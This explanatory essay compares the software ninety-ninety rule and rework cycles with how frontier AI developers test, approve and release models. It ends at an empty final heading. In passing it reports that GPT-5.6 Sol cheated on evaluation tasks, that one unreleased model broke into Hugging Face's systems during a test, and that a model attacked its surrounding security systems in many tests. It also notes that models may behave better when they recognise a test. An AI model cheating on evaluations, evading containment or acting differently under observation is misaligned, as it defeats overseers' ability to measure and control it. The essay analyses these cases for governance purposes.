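# The ninety-ninety rule and release sign-off for frontier AI models

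## The rule, "relatively done" work and the claim about AI releases

The ninety-ninety rule is a programmers' joke about why software finishes late. In the wording of Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, "the first 90 percent of the code accounts for the first 90 percent of ...", and the remaining tenth of the code "accounts for the other 90 percent". In a related pattern, some software teams are said to call a task "relatively done" when they have finished the planned work but nobody can sign it off until one last activity takes place, which may be a long way off.

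Companies that build the most capable AI models go through a process that looks similar. They test a new model for dangers, add protections and write up the results, and later someone approves its public release. Whether the ninety-ninety rule explains the time before approval depends on what people are doing during that time.

### Cargill's joke

The rule appeared in print in September 1985, in Jon Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, an instalment of his column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. It collected advice short enough for a car bumper, which Bentley had asked readers to send in that February. Cargill's entry appears under "Managing Software" as the "Rule of Credibility", a name that never caught on, according to the *Ninety-Ninety Rule* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang. The credit to Cargill is slightly uncertain, because Bentley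 warned that the name beside a rule usually belonged to whoever had mailed it to him, even if the sender had credited someone else. He also told readers to take every saying in the column with a grain of salt.

The joke is that the rule's two percentages add up to 180. Suppose a manager plans for 100 days. After 90 of them, the team has written 90 per cent of the code and the project appears to be on schedule. The last tenth then takes another 90 days, so the project finishes 80 per cent over plan. It was only halfway through when it seemed nine-tenths complete. Nobody measured these figures, and they matter less than the mistake they illustrate, which is that people near the end of a project misjudge how much work is left.

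Real projects have made that mistake on a larger scale. Mountain Goat Software's *Why Agile Teams Put So Much Emphasis on Being Done Each Iteration* recounts that Microsoft began work on Word for Windows in September 1984 and expected to need 12 months. Nine months later the team estimated that 13 months remained, and a year after that it estimated 11. The estimate stayed at about a year for nearly three years, and the product shipped after five years and three months. This fits another saying in the Jargon File even better than it fits Cargill's. The early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree supposedly held that the time remaining until a project's completion "tends to become constant".

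### Work that is finished and waiting

The claim that the ninety-ninety rule shows up in agile projects as "relatively done" circulates without a citation, and no known practitioner's account uses that exact phrase. Agile teams build software in short rounds, often of a few weeks, and try to end each one with something usable. Practitioners have written a good deal about related problems, but their accounts do not all describe the same thing.

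The closest match comes from a blog by the programmer Mark Needham (2009). In *Agile*, he compared ways of deciding when a "story", a small unit of planned functionality, counts as done. One was to have a business analyst on the client's side approve it. He wrote that teams could usually reach an analyst, so they avoided having stories "piled up waiting to be signed off". Stories can pile up this way even when nothing is wrong with them, because the person who can approve them is busy.

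Most other accounts are about work that was never finished. *Why Scrum Requires Completely “Done” Software Every Sprint* (2018), an article on the popular agile method Scrum, warns against "shades of Done". For example, a team might call a feature done before anyone has run the acceptance tests, which check that it does what the customer asked for. The team is then surprised when a user hits a serious bug, a security scan finds a hole, or the installation fails because a component is missing. The article calls all this "undone work". James Shore, in *AoAD2 Practice*, makes the same complaint about partly finished stories, which leave a team with "an unpredictable amount of work" before it can release anything.

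An approval can also come too soon. TechWell's *The Meaning of “Done”* (2012) describes a team that worked with the agile coach Brian Bozzuto and had a "done" column on its task board. After having trouble combining its work with other teams' code, the team renamed the column "done done", half in jest. The name became "done, done, DONE" after the team learned that the business side had signed off stories without full approval and that the systems staff were worried about performance.

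A comment on the Scrum article by the reader André Claaßen gives a purer example of waiting. Claaßen objected that the gap between releasable and released software is larger than the article allowed, because in many projects the customer does not want the new version yet, or "other circumstances prevent it".

Cargill's rule and "relatively done" are therefore different claims. The rule describes tasks that need more hours of work than anyone thought. When a task is "relatively done", no planned work remains, but days still pass while it sits untouched. A document that needs one hour of a director's attention can wait on a desk for six weeks, and better estimates of the remaining work would not shorten that wait. An anonymous entry in Bentley's column, "The job's not over until the paperwork's done," is closer to this situation than Cargill's entry is.

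### Safety cases and three dates

For AI models, the paperwork increasingly takes the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and it assumes that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. Good test results alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to argue that they are enough.

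"Safe enough" needs a definition too. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. In the process they describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers. Sign-off is the recorded decision to accept the remaining risk and allow release, made by someone with the authority to do so.

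A few other terms recur in developers' accounts of their releases.

- A **checkpoint** is one saved version of a model during training. Test results belong to the version that the testers had, which may differ from the version that the public gets. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For other models, outside testers have had to work with earlier ones.
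- A **safeguard** is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon.
- A **threshold** is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers a required safeguard or bars release. OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "High" in biological capability, for example, and so released it with the set of safeguards it already used for GPT-5.
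- A **system card** is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is one.

These terms separate three dates in the life of any model: when the safety work is complete, when someone accepts the risk, and when the model is released. The safety work is complete once the developer has run the planned tests, put the safeguards in place and written up the results. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also separates these steps. In the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code commit to determining whether a model's risks are acceptable, and then to deciding on that basis whether to proceed. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office how they made the decision, but they need not publish the explanation.

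Outsiders can usually see the release date, sometimes part of the testing, and seldom the date when the developer accepted the risk. GPT-5 is one of the better-documented cases. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked, so they are tentative. The list doesn't include a date when anyone at OpenAI accepted the risk. 1 August is only the date of one evaluator's preliminary findings, and the six days between then and the release could have included more testing, a wait for a meeting, a hard argument about risk, or launch preparations unrelated to safety.

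Safety testing does not always finish before release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but the outside experts it had asked to attack the model kept their access until late June, according to the same list. At least some of the testing therefore came after the launch, so there was no delay to explain between the end of safety work and the release.

### Three explanations for the gap

No published study appears to have applied the ninety-ninety rule, or the idea of "relatively done" work, to AI safety cases. The closest uses are about engineering. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'* reports a lecture in which Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at the self-driving car company Waymo, adapted the rule. He said the first 90 per cent of the technology had taken 10 per cent of the time, and the last 10 per cent required ten times the initial effort, with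 a bigger team, better sensors and more testing. *We are terrible at estimating progress with AI*, a blog post by sfrancisatx, cites Cargill to argue that people misjudge how far along AI projects are.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a related idea, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each step up in reliability, from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes roughly the same engineering effort. These gains matter because failures compound. If each step of a hundred-step task succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time. Because all of this is about how much work the end of a project takes, and not about a finished safety case that awaits a decision, evidence for the comparison has to come from the release record.

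That record could show at least three things. The one closest to Cargill's rule is **rework**, in which the developer counted the safety work as finished and then someone found a flaw, such as a way round the filter or a test that had measured the wrong thing. If rework explains the gap, the record should contain new flaws and fixes dated within the gap, and probably a new checkpoint or a revised safeguard at the end. The gap should also be longer when the flaws are more numerous or harder to fix. A model released in the same form it had when the gap began is poor evidence for rework.

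Under **waiting**, which is "relatively done" in the strict sense, nobody does anything to the model. The length of the gap depends on the schedule of an outside evaluator, a board or a government office. Two models with very different safety cases should wait about equally long if they join the same queue on the same day. Bentley's column includes Little's formula, under which the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time each one stays. The formula has no term for the quality of the safety case. If an evaluator has six models on its books on average and takes in two a month, a model stays for three months on average.

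However, a shortage of evaluators does not prove that developers delay releases. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing are straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models, and that models could reach the public before anyone knows what they can do. If developers release models without waiting for evaluators, the shortage will make testing less thorough but hardly change release dates.

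The remaining explanation is a **threshold decision**, in which the safety case is complete and the decision-makers have read it and answered "no" or "not yet". The gap should then end when new evidence puts the model on the safe side of the threshold, a stronger safeguard lowers the risk, or the company rewrites its rule. A release that follows a long refusal without any of these changes would count against this explanation.

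METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how the evidence needed for sign-off can depend on how close a model seems to a threshold. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated on many of the tasks. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270, well outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of its figures robust. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. If that other evidence had put the model near the threshold, a spread from 11 to 270 hours would have been little help, and whoever had to sign off would have needed better evidence or the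 willingness to decide without it.

One delay can contain all three. Under the EU code, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again, so a refusal at a threshold creates new work. That work may produce a new checkpoint, which may need another slot with an outside evaluator. A repair that takes an afternoon can therefore delay the release by weeks. Asking what would have shortened each part of the delay helps to classify it. For example, an earlier slot with the evaluator would have cut the weeks of waiting but would not have repaired the filter.

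## Why software projects stay at ninety per cent

Fred Brooks made nearly the same observation in earnest ten years before Cargill's joke appeared in print. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote that coding is "90 percent finished" for half of the total coding time and that debugging is "99 percent complete" most of the time.

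Brooks put much of the blame on vague milestones. A team can announce "planning complete" almost whenever it likes, whereas a program either passes all its test cases or fails some. He thought that people seldom lie about a sharp milestone but can deceive themselves about a vague one. He also cited studies of government contractors on large projects. Contractors who had overestimated how long an activity would take steadily lowered their estimates once the work began. Those who had underestimated it hardly changed their estimates until about three weeks before the work was due.

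Later researchers called the pattern the "90% syndrome". *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a project that gets to about 90 per cent on schedule, then stalls and takes roughly twice as long as planned. Ford and Sterman studied two chip projects, which they called Python and Rattlesnake, at a semiconductor company. Python was 73 per cent complete when it was due in week 39, and finished in week 69. Rattlesnake was 79 per cent complete when it was due in week 34, and finished in week 81 because tests of two successive prototypes each turned up serious problems. Neither had reached 90 per cent by its due date, so the name is loose. A senior manager at one company told Ford and Sterman that it could predict a finish date "plus or minus a project", and that its products took 225 per cent of the projected time on average.

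### Low estimates and poor visibility

Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, looked for the cause by applying a computer simulation of software development to a NASA project. The simulation used system dynamics, a method for tracking how quantities such as staffing and finished work affect one another over time. He concluded that two problems together cause the syndrome: the original estimate is too low, and managers can't measure progress accurately because they can't see it.

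Either problem alone would probably do less damage. Managers who could see how much work was finished would notice a low estimate early and correct it. But half-written software is hard to inspect, so managers are tempted to measure progress by the time spent. GAO's *Statusing Progress*, part of a scheduling guide from the US government's audit office, gives the example of an activity that has used 80 per cent of its scheduled time but accomplished 10 per cent of the work.

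### The rework cycle

A team can also be wrong about work it has already finished. Cooper (1993), in *The rework cycle*, built an explanation of late projects around this mistake, based on his consulting firm's analysis of dozens of large developments. Work moves through the cycle like this:

1. Every task starts in a pool of work to be done.
2. The team works through the pool, at a pace that depends on its size and productivity.
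3. It does some of the tasks correctly, and these never need attention again. The others contain errors that nobody has noticed, so the team counts them as done too. Cooper called them "undiscovered rework".
4. A test, or someone whose own work depends on the task, exposes the error. This may take months or even years.
5. The task goes back in the queue. The team does it again and may get it wrong again.

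Cooper called the share of work done correctly its "quality". Let *q* be that share and *W* the number of tasks. The first pass covers *W* tasks and leaves (1 − *q*)*W* of them flawed. The second pass covers those and leaves (1 − *q*)²*W* flawed, and so on. The total effort, counted in tasks, is

*W* + (1 − *q*)*W* + (1 − *q*)²*W* + … = *W*/*q*

If the team gets only a fifth of its tasks right on each pass, it does five times the planned work. Cooper's companion article, *The Rework Cycle* (1993), gives the same figure.

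A fuller example is a project of 100 tasks with a team that completes ten a week. The team does half the tasks in each pass correctly (*q* = 0.5), and nobody looks for flaws until the pass is over. Any fractions of a task are averages.

| Pass | Tasks worked on | Weeks taken | Ends in week | Tasks correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 87.5 |
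| 4 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 93.75 |

Each pass takes half as long as the one before, so the total approaches 20 weeks, which matches the formula's 200 tasks at ten a week. At week 10 the team has been through every task once and reports 100 per cent. Checks then find 50 flawed tasks, and the figure drops to 50 per cent. It climbs back to 100 at week 15, drops to 75, and continues to rise and fall by smaller amounts. The rework after the first pass takes another ten weeks, as long as the first pass, just as the two parts of the project in Cargill's joke take equal time.

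They are equal only because *q* is 0.5. In general, the tail lasts (1 − *q*)/*q* times as long as the first pass. With *q* at 0.9, the tail would take just over a week, and with *q* at 0.2 it would take 40 weeks. The example also assumes that redoing a task takes as long as doing it the first time. Cooper noted that later revisions usually take less effort, which would shorten the tail.

### Finding flaws sooner

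The reports in this example are misleading because the flaws are all found at once. If someone checked each task as soon as it was done, the team could add five correct tasks to its report every week. The figure would rise in a straight line, to 50 per cent at week 10 and 100 per cent at week 20. The team would do the same amount of work, but it would not report in week 10 that the project was finished.

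Now suppose that each flaw takes two weeks to come to light. The team produces five flawed tasks a week, so from the second week on, ten of the tasks it counts as done have undiscovered flaws (by Little's formula again, five a week times two weeks). The reported figure is therefore ten points too high. It reaches 60 per cent at week 10 and 100 per cent at week 18, when only 90 tasks are correct. Getting down to less than one flawed task takes about eight more weeks, but the team has less than two weeks of work to do in that time and spends the rest waiting for flaws to turn up. A higher *q* also narrows the gap, to two points at 0.9.

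Real flaws usually stay undiscovered for longer than that. Cooper estimated that flaws in design work typically take between a quarter and three-quarters of the original schedule to discover. In the meantime other people build on the flawed work, and some of what they build has to be redone too. *W*/*q* leaves out this extra work, which earlier discovery can reduce while also making the reports more accurate. In Cooper's simulations, earlier discovery shortened schedules most when quality was neither very high nor very low. It helps little when a team gets nearly everything right, because there are few flaws to find, or when a team gets nearly everything wrong, because the repairs will probably be flawed too.

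Projects may also stall near the end rather than in the middle because flaws are discovered late. In a teaching model from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013), the time needed to find a flaw stays constant for the first half of the project, then falls to 45 per cent of its starting value when the project is 80 per cent complete and to 20 per cent when it is 90 per cent complete. These numbers were assumed for a class rather than measured, but they fit the usual order of events, in which thorough testing comes late and errors made over months surface together.

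An honest manager could report 90 per cent when the true figure was 75 or 80, under conditions Cooper considered typical. One of his clients had 1,000 people on a project that seemed to be between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. A year later it seemed to have made no progress, and the client called this the "lost year". Cooper concluded that real progress had risen from perhaps 30 per cent to 60 per cent while the reported figure stayed at about 70. The team had spent much of the year finding and fixing faults in work it had already counted as done.

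Cooper estimated *q* for dozens of projects, with values ranging from below 0.1 to 0.9. Commercial software projects did best, needing at most about one and a half full rounds of rework, while military aerospace projects typically needed at least four. He acknowledged that the sample was biased because managers rarely call in consultants when a project is going smoothly. A team can estimate its own *q* from its records. If 500 documents went through a first revision and 350 of those then needed a second, *q* for the first revision was 1 − 350/500, or 0.3.

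### Flaws that people keep to themselves

Cooper's account doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but Ford and Sterman (2003), in *The Liar's Club*, found that engineers often knew about flaws and kept quiet. The title comes from a large defence contractor, where people called the weekly meeting of project team leaders "the liars' club". Each leader hid that his part was late and hoped somebody else would have to confess first, because the schedule would then slip and the others could catch up without taking any blame. An engineer at an electronics company told Ford and Sterman that designers regularly put off revealing problems to avoid the paperwork for a formal design change.

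To estimate the damage, Ford and Sterman simulated a project with several phases, such as product definition, design and prototype testing. The phases overlap, a practice known as concurrent development, which saves time but means that people in the later phases start from incomplete information. People in each phase check their own work and miss some errors, which those in another phase may find later and send back. Ford and Sterman fitted the simulation to Python, partly by asking its staff how much each phase could do with what the previous one had released. The simulated project stalled even without staff shortages. If they are right, hiring more people would do little for a project in this state.

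Increasing the overlap by 50 per cent cut the project's duration by 22 per cent, but a second increase of the same size cut it by only 6 per cent more. The first increase also raised the errors left in the finished product from 5 to 6.7 per cent of the project's scope.

Ford and Sterman then compared a version of Python in which nobody concealed anything with one in which staff in the three earlier phases concealed every flaw they found. Concealment made progress look faster for most of the original 39 weeks. Then testing exposed the errors, and reported progress fell for about ten weeks. The project finished 15 weeks later than without concealment. Total work rose from 134 to 200 per cent of the project's scope, and the errors left at the end rose from under 1 per cent to 6.8 per cent.

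These results come from a simulation of one project, and full concealment is an extreme case. Ford and Sterman estimated that staff on the real Python project had concealed about half of the flaws they found, though their fieldwork suggested that the share was often higher elsewhere. The incentives they describe make that plausible. A team leader who admits a problem may take the blame for the whole delay, and one who exposes a colleague's problem can expect retaliation. Each leader is therefore safest staying silent, even though this delays the project further.

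### Counting only accepted work

Two common remedies change what a team may count as progress. Under the **0/100 rule**, a task earns no credit until someone accepts it, and then it earns full credit. If a project has 100 tasks and each is 90 per cent finished, a report that gives partial credit shows 90 per cent, while one that follows the 0/100 rule shows zero. t2informatik's *What is the 90-90 Rule?* recommends the 0/100 rule to avoid the mistake in Cargill's joke. SAP's project software offers a milder version, which caps a task's completion percentage until someone enters its finish date.

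The rule works best with small tasks, because a ten-week task would show zero progress for ten weeks. An article in Modern Analyst recommends tasks of one or two days, which it calls "inch-pebbles" to distinguish them from milestones.

However, the 0/100 rule's refusal of partial credit doesn't uncover flaws. In the 100-task project, the team had completed every task by week 10. If it had accepted its own work without testing it, it would have reported 100 per cent under the rule. The team also has to specify what acceptance requires.

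Scrum teams do this with a **Definition of Done**, a list of the standards that a piece of the product must meet before release. *What is a Definition of Done?*, from Scrum.org, describes it as a commitment by the developers. The Scrum Guide, Scrum's official rulebook, says that a team should not release an item that falls short, or even show it at the review that ends each round of work. According to the study notes *Definition of Done*, the item goes back on the to-do list. If the standards include tests that catch the flaws, the 100-task project's reported progress follows the straight line that reaches 50 per cent at week 10. The project still takes 20 weeks unless the team also gets more tasks right the first time.

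Neither remedy solves the problem when someone outside the team, such as a customer or a regulator, must accept the work. If the Definition of Done includes that person's approval, the developers are committing to something they can't deliver by themselves. Under the 0/100 rule, a finished task that has waited six weeks for a signature then scores zero, like a task nobody has started. If the definition leaves the approval out, the report can reach 100 per cent while the product still can't be released, and the work is only "relatively done". Smaller tasks don't help, because the wait for approval is just as long.

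Brooks's solution was to list approvals as separate milestones, each with its own date. In the sample report he printed, several specifications were overdue for approval. A manager can see from such a report that the delay is no longer in the programming, though the report doesn't speed up the approver.

An outside approver may also be the first to find the flaws, as when testers with a queue of AI models to check discover a way round a new model's filter. The approver's turnaround time then becomes the discovery time. If each flaw in the 100-task project took six weeks to discover instead of two, the project's reported progress would reach 100 per cent at week 14 with 30 tasks still wrong.

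## How a developer decides to release a model

At a frontier AI company, the person who accepts the risk of a release is usually an executive of that company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for testing models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all three planned to test models during training, before deployment and usually afterwards, and had conditions for halting if the safeguards were inadequate. The companies differ more in who makes the decision and what evidence that person needs.

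### OpenAI's advisers and executives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.

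The decision takes up to six steps:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The staff use a version that almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.
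3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
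6. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

The advisory group can't delay a release by failing to reach a view, because OpenAI explicitly lets its executives decide without the group. If a finished report sits in the group's queue for weeks, the executives have chosen to leave it there. They also appoint the group's members and chair.

A Safeguards Report contains much of what a safety case would, though OpenAI doesn't call it one. It has since adopted the term for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

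OpenAI's process for training gives reviewers more power than the one for release. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that someone who did not write the safety case must first look for holes in it and write a "dissent report". The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

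It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who assess these risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the research leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

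The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds.
- People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
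- AI could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's main written argument about these dangers is its Risk Report. Company experts draft it, colleagues look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence, and outside experts usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment should follow.

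They must approve the report before they have to send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board. The policy normally gives neither body a vote, but both must approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. Otherwise, the people who approve a release can rely on an argument written for earlier models, along with new test results. Similarly, OpenAI's framework doesn't require a new review of a deployment if an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. Reusing an argument saves time, but someone still has to judge whether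 it applies to the new model.

Anthropic's policy recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that the danger at each threshold is under control, which is close to recommending a safety case. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it does commit to explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. A Risk Report could therefore describe a serious risk and still support a release.

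### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's tests include "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. Under the company's rule, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), staff then prepare a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The rule gives three examples, joined by "and/or": Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Outsiders can't tell from this wording which council would have to give approval in a particular case, or whether more than one would.

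Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also required a safety case for any model that had reached one of the dangerous levels, and would not release the model generally until a governance body had found the case adequate. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind came closest to the process that Buhl and colleagues describe.

### Why finishing every task is not enough

At all three companies, staff can complete every test and report and still get the answer "no". A simple rule for release makes the reason clearer:

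Release only if *U* ≤ *T*, and *s*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢ for every required safeguard *i*.

Here *U* is the upper bound on risk argued for in the safety case, and *T* is the highest risk the company will accept. Each safeguard's measured performance is *s*ᵢ, and the standard it must meet is *m*ᵢ. Anyone could apply the rule with these numbers, but they are difficult to get.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states *T* as a probability. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, and weighing risks against benefits doesn't produce a fixed limit. *U* is also hard to establish. The rule requires an upper bound on risk, but OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. Someone has to argue from the test results to an upper bound on risk, and the person who signs off on the release has to judge that argument.

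In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company decided that it had not, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Ruling it out required assessments more subjective than the company wanted, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

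The structure of a safety case can matter as much as the evidence in it. Suppose that a developer wants to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and that its safety case needs all five of these claims to be true:

1. The testers found everything dangerous that the model can do.
2. The filter blocks dangerous requests.
3. Monitoring catches anyone who gets past the filter before they do serious harm.
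4. Nobody can steal the model.
5. The version that the public gets behaves like the version that the testers had.

The staff have finished all the work on each claim, and the reviewers are 90 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A progress report would show 100 per cent, but the reviewers should be only about 59 per cent confident in the safety case. To be 90 per cent confident in the whole case, they would need to be about 98 per cent confident in each claim.

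Suppose the fourth claim is false. The other four are still true, so 80 per cent of the tasks are sound, but the safety case fails because it needs every claim. A thief who runs the stolen model on his own computers never encounters the filter or the monitoring, however well they work. In most projects, by contrast, a team that is 80 per cent done has produced something useful.

The 59 per cent figure depends on the claims being independent. Otherwise, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, and it would be near the top if the same mistake tended to undermine several claims at once. For example, a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could mislead people about both its abilities and its safeguards.

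The developer could also change the argument. Under OpenAI's framework, a single claim can be enough to deal with a given route to harm. If either the filter or the monitoring would be enough alone, the chance that at least one works is 99 per cent. Multiplying that by the probabilities of the other three claims gives about 72 per cent. The tests and results are the same, but the safety case is stronger because it no longer needs both the filter and the monitoring to work.

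A model may be harmless even if its safety case is flawed, so 59 per cent confidence in a safety case doesn't imply a 41 per cent chance of disaster. But the doubt can still account for most of the risk. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million if the safety case is right (the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch) and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 2,400, or roughly 4,000 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but even one in 100,000 would put the overall risk at about 40 times the limit.

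### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced such a decision in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments.

A model meets the threshold if it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

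OpenAI had not yet written down what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its April 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of such a model until it had done so, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, continued the rest, and began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could take actions. It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework required, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical.

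OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

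OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as at release.

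On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical under the same two-part definition as before. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

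In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It gave several pieces of evidence:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task | 56% of tests | None |

These are large improvements, but the post has no pass mark for either test. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the forbidden requests, so OpenAI was relying partly on filters, monitoring and limits on access to stop those. It planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. It was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it announced that they were good enough. OpenAI did not say who had decided that the evidence so far was sufficient, or when.

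Of the three explanations for a delay, a threshold decision fits best here. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections. The 25 days between the warning and the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient included new safeguards and new tests, so the delay involved more than waiting for sign-off.

As in Cargill's joke, a large amount of work appeared near the end. It appeared because the model turned out to be more dangerous than earlier ones, so OpenAI had to do more before releasing it. This could have happened even if nobody had misjudged how much of the original work was left. The Hugging Face incident did cause some rework, because it exposed weaknesses in research systems already in use. OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to that incident, so the pause should not count as time spent on Astra's threshold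 decision.

OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In the 1 September post, the company promised only that it would be available "soon", so the post doesn't show how long after that judgement the release came.

### Rules that change

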